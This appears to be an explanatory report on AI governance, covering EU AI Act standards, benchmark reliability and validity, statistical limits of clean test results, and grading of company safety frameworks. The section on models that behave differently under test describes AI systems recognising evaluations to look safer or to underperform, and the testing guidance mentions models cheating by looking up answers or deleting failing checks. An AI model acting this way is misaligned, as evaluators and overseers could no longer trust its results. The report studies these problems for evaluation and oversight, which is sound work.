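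EN 18286 is also difficult to use alone. Nannini and colleagues describe the European standards as a "dependency graph, not a checklist". For instance, a quality management system must include procedures for managing risk, and a provider will struggle to write good ones without the risk management standard. This dependence is practical rather than formal. According to Smith, the draft of EN 18286 avoided normative references to other standards by design and included mapping tables for information instead. That gives companies flexibility, but conformity with EN 18286 therefore doesn't prove conformity with the standards in its tables.

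### The other requested standards

In July 2026 Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, reported the status of most of the drafts in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The table combines that report with Nannini and colleagues' description of each draft's purpose. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Articles | Document | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
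| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284 | With the Commission in July; consultation expected in September |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | With the Commission in July; consultation expected in September |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 | prEN 18229-1 | Public consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | Working draft in early 2026 |
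| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | None listed | Absent from the July report |

Several supporting documents add technical detail on topics including computer vision evaluation, logging, language systems and performance measurement. The computer vision draft, prEN 18281, had completed its consultation by July. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that six of the most delayed drafts could go straight to publication after a favourable vote at the consultation stage, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026. The Commission would still have to cite each standard after that.

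Even when the set of standards is complete, parts of it may be out of date. AI agents are systems that plan and carry out a series of actions, such as sending emails or changing records, with little human involvement. Nannini and colleagues report that research cataloguing how attackers can exploit agents came too late for the drafting of the cybersecurity standard, and that the working documents of January 2026 did not reflect it. They also cite The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

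International standards have a similar problem. Under ISO/IEC 42005, which covers impact assessment, an organisation should identify the people its system affects. This works for a single agent, but the standard has no method for tracing effects from one agent to another. For example, a recruitment agent might delegate reference checks to a second agent, which then contacts an applicant's current employer and reveals that she is looking for another job. An assessment of the first agent could miss that harm.

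#### What the bias standard may leave open

The draft on bias, prEN 18283, is especially relevant to the Rotterdam company. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. Nannini and colleagues expect the data standard to refer to prEN 18283 for these duties. In early 2026, prEN 18283 was still a confidential working draft, so outsiders could not check how precise it was.

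Standard setters are reluctant to set thresholds for fundamental rights, so providers will probably still have to make the hardest choices. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) predicts that the accuracy standard will mostly regulate procedure and leave the key decisions to providers and, in the end, to enforcement agencies. Bias involves at least as many value judgments as accuracy, because a provider has to decide which groups to compare, what to measure and how large a gap to tolerate.

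The choice of measure alone can change the verdict. In its second test, the company's tool shortlisted 196 of 220 suitable men and 157 of 180 suitable women. Suppose 1,100 men and 900 women applied, and the tool also shortlisted 57 unsuitable men and 86 unsuitable women.

| Measure | Men | Women | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants whom the tool shortlists | 196 of 220 (89.1%) | 157 of 180 (87.2%) | 1.9 |
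| All applicants whom the tool shortlists | 253 of 1,100 (23.0%) | 243 of 900 (27.0%) | 4.0 |
| Shortlisted applicants who are suitable | 196 of 253 (77.5%) | 157 of 243 (64.6%) | 12.9 |

With a three-point limit, the tool passes on the first measure and fails on the other two. The second gap favours women, but the third could hurt them because recruiters might learn to distrust the tool's recommendations of women.

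The company can't always achieve equality on all three measures. Among either men or women, the share of applicants who are both suitable and shortlisted equals the second measure multiplied by the third, and also the first measure multiplied by the proportion of applicants who are suitable. If that proportion differs between men and women, equal results on the second and third measures force unequal results on the first. Somebody therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most for hiring. If prEN 18283 requires only that the provider choose a measure and document its reasons, two companies could both comply and reach opposite conclusions about the same tool.

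### How far to trust a gap analysis

A high coverage score shows that a document addresses a subject, not that its advice works. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which has categorised more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents, scores coverage of each type of risk from 1 to 3. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), a 3 requires comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically at least a paragraph long. This scale is reasonable for finding out which risks governments have neglected, but a page of ineffective procedures could score 3, while a single sentence setting a strict and effective limit might score less.

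Ratings also depend on the rater. The JRC describes its study of the work plan as an expert-based analysis, and experts can disagree about whether a vague clause covers a precise requirement. One check is to have two people rate the same matches independently. If each rates 70 of 100 matches as "covered", they would agree on about 58 by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. If the two raters actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which is roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Researchers who get that score shouldn't put much weight on small differences between standards.

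Coverage is hard to judge partly because the Act and the standards are difficult to map line by line. Aiyankovil and Lewis point out in *Harmonizing AI Data Governance* that this is because the two came out of different consensus processes. One legal sentence may correspond to parts of six clauses, with no single clause covering it fully.

Crosswalks, which are tables matching the clauses of one document with those of another, can also contain plain mistakes. A later check of the crosswalk in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to an AI coding tool, found wrong ISO/IEC 42001 clause numbers in seven rows. The crosswalk had also listed only four of the five abilities that Article 14 requires for human oversight. It omitted an important one, the ability to decide not to use the system or to override its output.

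Software can speed up the work, but it also makes errors. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) tested a program that extracts cross-references from legislation. All 306 references it found in the AI Act were correct, but it missed 44, about one in eight, mostly because their wording was unusual. For a gap analysis, omissions are worse than false matches, because a reviewer reading the finished table can spot a wrong reference but not a missing requirement.

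An accurate crosswalk can also mislead. Tesseract Academy, which publishes material on AI governance, counted 281 references in a US government crosswalk from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to ISO/IEC 42001. Of these, 202 pointed to the guidance in Annex B and 79 to the mandatory clauses. None pointed to Annex A, the list of controls that auditors go through in a certification audit. Annex B explains how to implement the controls in Annex A, so a careful reader can trace one to the other, but a company using the crosswalk to prepare for certification would have to do that tracing itself.

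Checking any of this requires access to the standards. The handbook's reviewers could not confirm its references to ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard, because ISO charges for the text and they had access only to third-party summaries.

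## Do the tests measure what they claim to measure?

A standard can cover every legal requirement and still rely on tests that give misleading results. The Rotterdam company, for example, treats experienced recruiters' opinions of old applications as the truth about who is suitable. If those recruiters underrated people with career breaks, a tool that underrates them too will pass its accuracy test.

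Many tests of language models are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. How trustworthy a benchmark score is depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent the result is when the test is repeated under the same conditions. Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from the result.

### How to test a test

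The simplest check of reliability is to run the same test several times. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes more than 500 benchmark runs in which researchers tested 14 leading models as agents, with five attempts at each task. The same agent often succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed on another, although the task had not changed.

An average score doesn't show this. Suppose two agents each complete 70 of 100 tasks. One completes the same 70 every time, so its owner can give the other 30 to a person. The other has a 70% chance of success at each task, so if it attempted every task five times, it would succeed all five times on only about 17 of them (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Both agents could get the same score on a single run. More accurate models aren't necessarily much more reliable. The Princeton researchers found that, among models released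 between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only marginally.

A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a program that ranked applicants by CV length would produce the same ranking every time. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) borrows several kinds of validity from educational and psychological testing. The table explains four of them, with examples from the paper and from the CV-ranking tool.

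| Kind of validity | What the evaluator asks | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | A fairness test of a CV-ranking tool compares men with women but leaves out age and disability |
| Criterion | Does the score predict, or agree with, something the evaluator can measure directly? | A score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems might predict accuracy on questions from a linear algebra textbook |
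| Construct | Does the test capture the abstract property, and only that property? | Olympiad problems might capture skill at competitions more than mathematical reasoning |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | A model that does well on multiple-choice science questions might do worse when it has to write its own answers |

Salaudeen and colleagues also include consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a test. For example, if developers train their models to raise a score that buyers or regulators watch, the score can rise without any improvement in the ability the test is meant to measure.

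Construct validity is usually the hardest kind of validity to establish because nobody can observe a property like reasoning directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that compare the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure mathematical reasoning should rank models in broadly similar ways (convergent validity), and their scores should correlate less with scores on benchmarks for other abilities than with each other (discriminant validity). A "reasoning" benchmark that correlates equally well with all the others may only be measuring general capability.

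Whether a test is valid depends on the claim being made, because the same score can support one claim and not another. Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate this with GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by experts. A high score is fairly direct evidence that a model can answer such questions, if the questions cover the three subjects well. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer open questions from specialised fields, and much weaker evidence of a general ability to reason.

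The evidence an evaluator needs therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is about what the test directly measures, content and external validity matter most. A claim about some other measurable result, such as performance in a PhD qualifying exam, also needs criterion validity. A claim about an abstract ability needs construct validity. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief by four of the same researchers, turns this into questions for policymakers about what exactly is claimed, what the company tested, and whether the two match. The answers can have legal consequences, because the AI Act refers to benchmarks as one indicator of whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and developers of models that do have considerably more obligations.

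### How carefully researchers build benchmarks

Researchers often publish benchmarks without this kind of evidence. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and found 2,189 that matched their keywords. A language model screened these down to 522, which experts checked by hand. A team of 29 reviewers then recorded how each benchmark's developers defined what it measured, chose the tasks and scored the answers, and what they claimed.

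About 78% of the papers defined the ability or behaviour they set out to measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is typical, since people disagree about what counts as harm. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 12% took all their questions from readily available data. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

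Questions chosen for convenience can distort a score. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. They also examined GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and judged it a generally valid test of school mathematics. But models did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, which suggests that some had been trained on the originals or something close to them. This is called contamination, and it means that scores partly reflect memory rather than reasoning.

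The review's exact percentages deserve some caution. Most papers had only one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged a kappa of only 0.524. The sample also excluded benchmarks that companies released without presenting them at one of these conferences. And the reviewers judged what the papers reported, so a poorly documented benchmark could still be a good test, though its users would have little reason to think it was.

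### Which risks the popular benchmarks leave out

A well-made benchmark is of little use to a regulator if it tests for the wrong risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compares popular benchmarks with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code lists capabilities (things a model can do, such as assist in a cyberattack) and propensities (things it tends to do, such as state falsehoods as fact). The paper sorts benchmark questions into 13 capabilities and nine propensities, and a question can belong to more than one category.

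To choose the benchmarks, they read the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They left out benchmarks that test only coding or mathematics and selected five others, including MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions, to see whether it matched regulators' concerns better. Together, the six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions.

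That is too many to label by hand, so Prandi and colleagues used a language model. Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions, and three models then labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, and the team used it to classify the full set. The table gives their counts for the categories with the most questions and some of those with the fewest.

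| Category | Type | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | Propensity | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | Propensity | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | Propensity | 36,258 |
| Processing images, audio and other media | Capability | 9,502 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | Capability | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Capability | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | Capability | 17 |
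| Autonomy | Capability | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | Capability | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | Capability | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | Capability | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | Propensity | 0 |
| Poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems | Propensity | 0 |

Counts for some propensities differ by a few per cent between the paper's tables, but this doesn't affect the pattern. MMLU's size alone doesn't explain the imbalance. When Prandi and colleagues weighted each benchmark equally, hallucination still accounted for an average of 61.6% of the questions relevant to the code, and lack of reliability for 31.2%.

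Even the categories with many questions test their subjects less well than they appear to. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where the classification treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination and so doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from fabrication. Most of the questions about images and other media are in plain text, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram in words. About 96% of the bias questions come from a single benchmark, BBQ, which covers nine protected characteristics and reflects a mainly Western view of bias.

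Combining categories can be even more misleading. Prandi and colleagues grouped the categories under the code's four main systemic risks and found that 88.2% of questions had some connection with harmful manipulation, compared with 0.8% for cyber offence, 1.7% for chemical and similar weapons, and 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure is so high because hallucination and bias count as components of manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

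Prandi and colleagues argue that the gaps are too large for classification errors to explain, and for the small categories this seems right. If the classifier had missed nine out of ten questions about cyberattacks, the true number would be about 310, which is still less than 0.2% of the total. The counts of zero are a little less certain, because a random sample of 597 questions would contain almost none from the rarest categories, so the kappa scores provide very little evidence of how well the classifier recognises them.

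The choice of benchmarks matters more. Prandi and colleagues list SecureBio, a biology safety test, among the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported, but left it out of their six benchmarks. They also acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations from organisations such as METR. Their results therefore support the conclusion that popular public benchmarks alone can't provide enough evidence that a developer has assessed the risks in the code, but not the broader conclusion that nobody tests for these dangers.

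### What a clean result proves

Suppose an evaluator has a good test for a particular danger. She sends a model 300 harmful requests, and it refuses them all. The model could still comply with one such request in a hundred.

If a model fails with probability *p* on each request, and the requests are independent, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 1% is roughly the highest failure rate that is still plausible after 300 refusals, at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, the highest plausible failure rate is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is approximately 3/*n* when *p* is small. The same rule applies to flying hours without an accident.

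| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is only an upper limit, and the true rate could well be zero. The bound holds only if the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 requests are 30 requests, each phrased in ten ways. If the ten versions always succeed or fail together, the evaluator has only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to 10%. Failures in real use can also come in clusters, because once somebody posts a way around a model's safeguards online, thousands of people can repeat it.

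The trials must also be representative of real use, and they rarely are. Suppose 2% of the CVs the Rotterdam company's tool will process list foreign qualifications, and the tool misreads half of them. The overall failure rate is 1%, but a test set with only Dutch qualifications would never reveal it, however large it was. The mix of users also changes over time, and attackers look for inputs that the evaluator didn't try. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* therefore distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of questions the benchmark is meant to represent.

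The system being tested may also change. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, states that models offered under the same name by different providers may have materially different capabilities. Software bugs and changes to a provider's settings can also degrade a model without obviously affecting its average score.

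Finally, a trial counts as clean only if the scoring would have caught a failure. If an automatic grader detects only half of failures, the upper bound doubles, so 300 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 2%. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organisation, encountered this problem when it tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that people checking the raw data found invented content and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed. Grading errors can also make a system look worse than it is. The Princeton researchers found that wrong answer keys in one customer service benchmark made agents seem overconfident when they had solved the task.

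### Models that behave differently under test

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Some models behave differently when something in the input suggests that they are being tested. This is a failure of external validity, and it can make a model look safer than it is, either because the model behaves better than usual in a test of its conduct or because it does worse than it could in a test of dangerous abilities.

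Running more trials doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests in ordinary use but refuses all of them when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, the evaluator can run 3,000 trials, see no failures and put the upper bound on the compliance rate at 0.1%, a fiftieth of the true rate. If it recognises nine tests in ten, only 300 of the trials show how it behaves in ordinary use, and the evaluator doesn't know which ones.

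Evaluators can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may recognise a test without writing that it does, and that measuring this unspoken awareness is an open research problem. It advises evaluators to report any recognition they see and discuss how it might affect the results. Before judging the external validity of each study it reviews, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) checks whether the study tested for awareness of evaluation.

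A developer whose model passes such a test can claim that the model behaved safely under the test conditions. To claim that it will behave safely in use, the developer needs evidence that the model couldn't distinguish the test from real use, or that the difference didn't affect its behaviour. Without that evidence, "no failures in 3,000 trials" shouldn't count as an upper bound on the failure rate in use.

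### What testers should report

A reader can only judge these problems if the tester discloses how the test worked. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guide is voluntary and is mainly for technical staff who run automated benchmarks on language models and agents. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, a trade-press summary, and the Princeton comment describe its main recommendations. Testers should:

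- state what they want to measure and how they will use the result
- document what each benchmark measures, and whether it measures the target directly or serves as a proxy
- record the settings of the test, including how many times they run each question
- give confidence intervals or standard errors with the scores
- consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages
- limit their claims to what the benchmark can support

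The draft also describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating the safety of agents. In transcripts from the customer service benchmark, they found that the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the final scores did not show.

The international network's guidance builds on NIST's draft and is more specific on several points. Testers should record the exact version of the model, the provider that ran it and whether its safeguards were on. They should list the settings they tried and discarded, because reporting only the best result from 20 prompts overstates typical performance. They should tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another. The network calls failing to do this one of the most common and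 consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. Testers should also look for cheating, such as a model finding the answers online or deleting a check that its program would fail. Keeping the questions private helps with this, and NIST has started a programme that tests models on unseen data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Reporting uncertainty alone could have changed the outcome for the Rotterdam company. Its tool passed the second test with a gap of 1.9 percentage points, against a limit of three. But with shortlisting rates of 89.1% for 220 suitable men and 87.2% for 180 suitable women, the standard error of that gap is

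√(0.891 × 0.109 / 220 + 0.872 × 0.128 / 180) ≈ 0.033,

or 3.3 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 4.5 points in favour of women to 8.3 points in favour of men. The company can't rule out a gap almost three times its limit. If the gap stayed at 1.9 points, the company would need roughly 13,000 suitable applicants, instead of 400, to show with the same confidence that it was below three. An honest report would say that the test found no clear difference between men and women but was too small to show that the difference is acceptable.

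NFHA's letter, which 17 other organisations signed, argues that the most consequential decision is what to measure, and that the draft gives too little guidance on civil rights at that stage. The signatories note that existing benchmarks weren't designed to detect the kinds of discrimination that the law prohibits in areas such as housing, lending and employment. A tester could therefore follow every recommendation on statistics and transparency and still miss such discrimination. The signatories want explicit tests for discrimination in these areas, and advice on what to do when a test reveals harm.

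### Benchmarks as part of the evidence

Benchmarks are still useful because they are cheap and repeatable and let people compare models on the same questions. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that when a new training method improves scores on several benchmarks, it tends to improve performance on new tasks too. They also object to discarding a measurement just because it can't support the broadest claim made for it. A GPQA score is weak evidence of general reasoning, but it may still help a laboratory choose a model for answering chemistry questions.

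Prandi and colleagues likewise recommend that regulators ask for a "portfolio of evidence" that combines benchmarks with red-teaming, monitoring of systems in use, and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system has certain properties. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also a draft, describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to combine several kinds of test into an assessment that suits their goals. The international network suggests using automated tests more modestly, as a baseline or screening tool, with periodic human review.

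A portfolio is stronger than a single test only if its parts have different weaknesses. Suppose two tests each miss 20% of serious faults. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 4%. If both rely on the same automatic grader and miss the same faults, they still miss 20%, though passing both may give people more confidence. A model that recognises benchmarks may also recognise a red-teaming exercise, so combining the two may not help much. Monitoring in real use largely avoids that weakness because the evidence comes from the conditions that the claim is about, but it finds some faults only after they have affected people. For the Rotterdam company, a sensible portfolio might include the benchmark, a manual review of rejected CVs, and a regular check of whether the people the tool shortlists do well in the job. That last check would provide no evidence about the applicants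 the tool rejected unless the company also interviewed a random sample of them.

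## How do company safety frameworks and national rules score when graded?

No harmonised standard covers general-purpose models, so people who want to know how developers of the most capable models manage severe risks usually start with the companies' own frontier safety frameworks. Twelve companies published one after promising to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. People can grade these frameworks with a rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for scoring each one.

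These frameworks began as voluntary documents, but two sets of rules now refer to them. Developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires signatories whose models pose a systemic risk to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

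The Californian penalty therefore depends on what the company chose to write in its framework. A company that promises to stop training a model at a stated threshold breaks that promise if it continues, while one that says it "may consider" stopping has committed to almost nothing. This gives companies a reason to promise less and makes the wording of the frameworks worth close study.

### How to grade a document

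The most detailed grading so far comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. Its researchers took 65 criteria from the risk management framework of Campos and colleagues, which adapts the practices of older high-risk industries. Three of the study's six authors also helped write that framework, so the graders partly chose their own criteria. They gave each criterion a checklist and a weight, then scored the twelve company frameworks on every criterion at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%, producing 780 scores. For each score, they published the quotations they had relied on, their reasons and suggestions for improvement.

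The criterion on external audits shows how the scale works.

| Company | What its framework said about outside review | Score |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Annual external audits of compliance with the framework, and expert advice on assessments | 90% |
| Anthropic | Roughly annual outside reviews, limited to whether the company followed its procedures | 75% |
| OpenAI | Outside checks of security controls and safeguards, but no audit of compliance with the framework | 50% |
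| Cohere | Outside security testing and red-teaming | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | Possible use of outside expertise, with no commitment to an audit | 10% |

Firm wording ("we will") scores higher than discretionary wording ("we may"). The reasons for the scores are public, so readers can substitute their own judgement. For example, someone who thinks a purely procedural review is worth little could lower Anthropic's score on this item and recalculate the total. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

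### What SaferAI found in 2025

The overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment of risks | Identification of risks | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
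| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best practice of all twelve | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The criteria describe what SaferAI thinks a mature high-risk industry would do, and AI companies have had only a few years to develop such practices, so a score below 50% is not a failing mark. The last row is a fairer comparison. SaferAI combined the highest score any company achieved on each criterion, which gave 54%. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its peers would therefore score three times the median.

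The gap between that row and the median is widest for governance, at 55 percentage points, and narrowest for risk analysis, at 22. SaferAI suggests this is because companies can copy board risk committees and internal audits from banking or aviation but mostly haven't, while nobody yet has a good method for estimating the risks of frontier AI. If that's right, governance could improve quickly, and risk analysis needs research first. But the 54% may make the industry look better than it is. Sixteen of the 65 top scores came from companies outside the five that SaferAI counted as leaders in model capabilities. A company with a less capable model can promise strict measures that it doesn't expect to need soon.

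Some items were weak almost everywhere:

- On looking for risks that nobody has yet identified, nine companies scored 0% and none scored above 10%.
- All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and none stated one as a probability combined with a severity.
- The median score for measures against loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, was 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do.
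- No company scored above 10% on measurable targets for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them.
- All twelve scored 0% on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.
- Seven scored 0% on internal audit.

The companies did better on procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. So most frameworks describe how the company would reach a decision, but give outsiders little basis for predicting what it would decide.

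### What has changed since

These scores are now dated. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was grading them, and the researchers rescored both. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by a numerical example, a doubling of the pace of AI progress from 2020 to 2024. In the new version, it referred to "substantially accelerating" progress without a figure. It also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function".

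In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version of its policy, which SaferAI did not score. The new version dropped the company's commitment to pause whether or not its competitors did. Anthropic published a long explanation of the change, and SaferAI contrasts this with the unexplained revisions at the other two companies.

*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that by July 2026 expert reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. SaferAI's study gave its highest score for such commitments, 50%, to Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. At least three of those four scores are probably too high for the companies' current policies.

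Seven independent experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), according to Krishan (2026) in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. They used 37 indicators in six domains, and only four of the indicators concern safety frameworks. Grades in the safety frameworks domain ranged from B- to F. In the existential safety domain, which concerns threats to humanity's survival, no company scored above D+ and six failed.

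eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the overall scores of the top three, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives their scores a year earlier.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.01 (C) |

All three scores rose over a period in which, according to the reviewers, the companies retreated from their pause commitments. This is possible because each score is an average over six domains, which can rise even when a company drops one important promise. The institute also changes its indicators between editions (SaferAI counted 33 in an earlier one), so Anthropic's gain of 0.02 means almost nothing. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F overall in 2026. DeepSeek and Mistral are missing from SaferAI's table because they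 had published no framework to grade.

Graders can also rank the same companies differently. SaferAI placed Meta just above Google DeepMind, at 21% and 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. SaferAI says such differences arise because it scored only the text of the frameworks, while other graders also give credit for safety research and documentation of individual models. A buyer interested in a company's overall conduct would want the broader assessment, but a lawyer who wants to know what a company can violate under SB 53 needs the framework's text.

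### What a framework requires and what it only allows

A percentage score doesn't show whether a framework requires anyone to do anything. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines that question using affordance theory, which studies what actions an object makes possible, and for whom. The paper treats OpenAI's April 2025 framework as the object and classifies each passage by whether it demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows an action by the company's leadership, its internal Safety Advisory Group or a committee of its board. Only passages that demand or refuse an action leave these parties no choice.

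They first compared the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk compiled at MIT. The framework didn't require evaluation in any of them. It requested evaluation of some risks in three categories, covering biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI, and it requested research in three more. In the other 18, it allowed evaluation but didn't request it.

Coggins and colleagues then looked at who makes the decisions. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) appoints its members and may reject its advice or decide without it. The board committee may review and reverse the leadership's decisions. Coggins and colleagues class this as a request for oversight because the text does not require the committee to act.

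SaferAI read the same passages and gave OpenAI's advisory group and board committee 90% each. Both readings are accurate. OpenAI earned its scores by setting up the two bodies and describing their roles, which most companies had not done. The affordance analysis found that neither body is certain to stop a dangerous release. A regulator should want both results, because a company can score well for having a committee that is never required to intervene.

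Some of the paper's labels go too far. It concludes that the framework "encourages" the release of models with a "medium" capability for severe harm, because OpenAI removed that level from the document and requires no extra safeguards for it. "Allows" would be more accurate. The paper also argues that the framework can't demand anything, partly because it is materially just a PDF file. By that reasoning, no company policy could demand anything, however strict its wording, so the method partly determines the headline finding in advance. SB 53 also weakens the argument, since breaking a promise in such a file can now lead to a fine. The paper's specific findings about which risks the framework leaves out and who can overrule whom are more useful.

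### Grading countries

National rules are harder to grade than company policies because they are spread over many documents. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading a country's whole portfolio of laws, strategies, guidance, mandates and budgets, as it stood on a stated date. Otherwise, a grader could pick a country's most impressive law and overlook that no agency has the staff to enforce it. The rubric has 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, the rights of affected people, and social and economic benefit. Graders score each sub-criterion from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive), and the categories count equally unless the graders declare other weights in advance.

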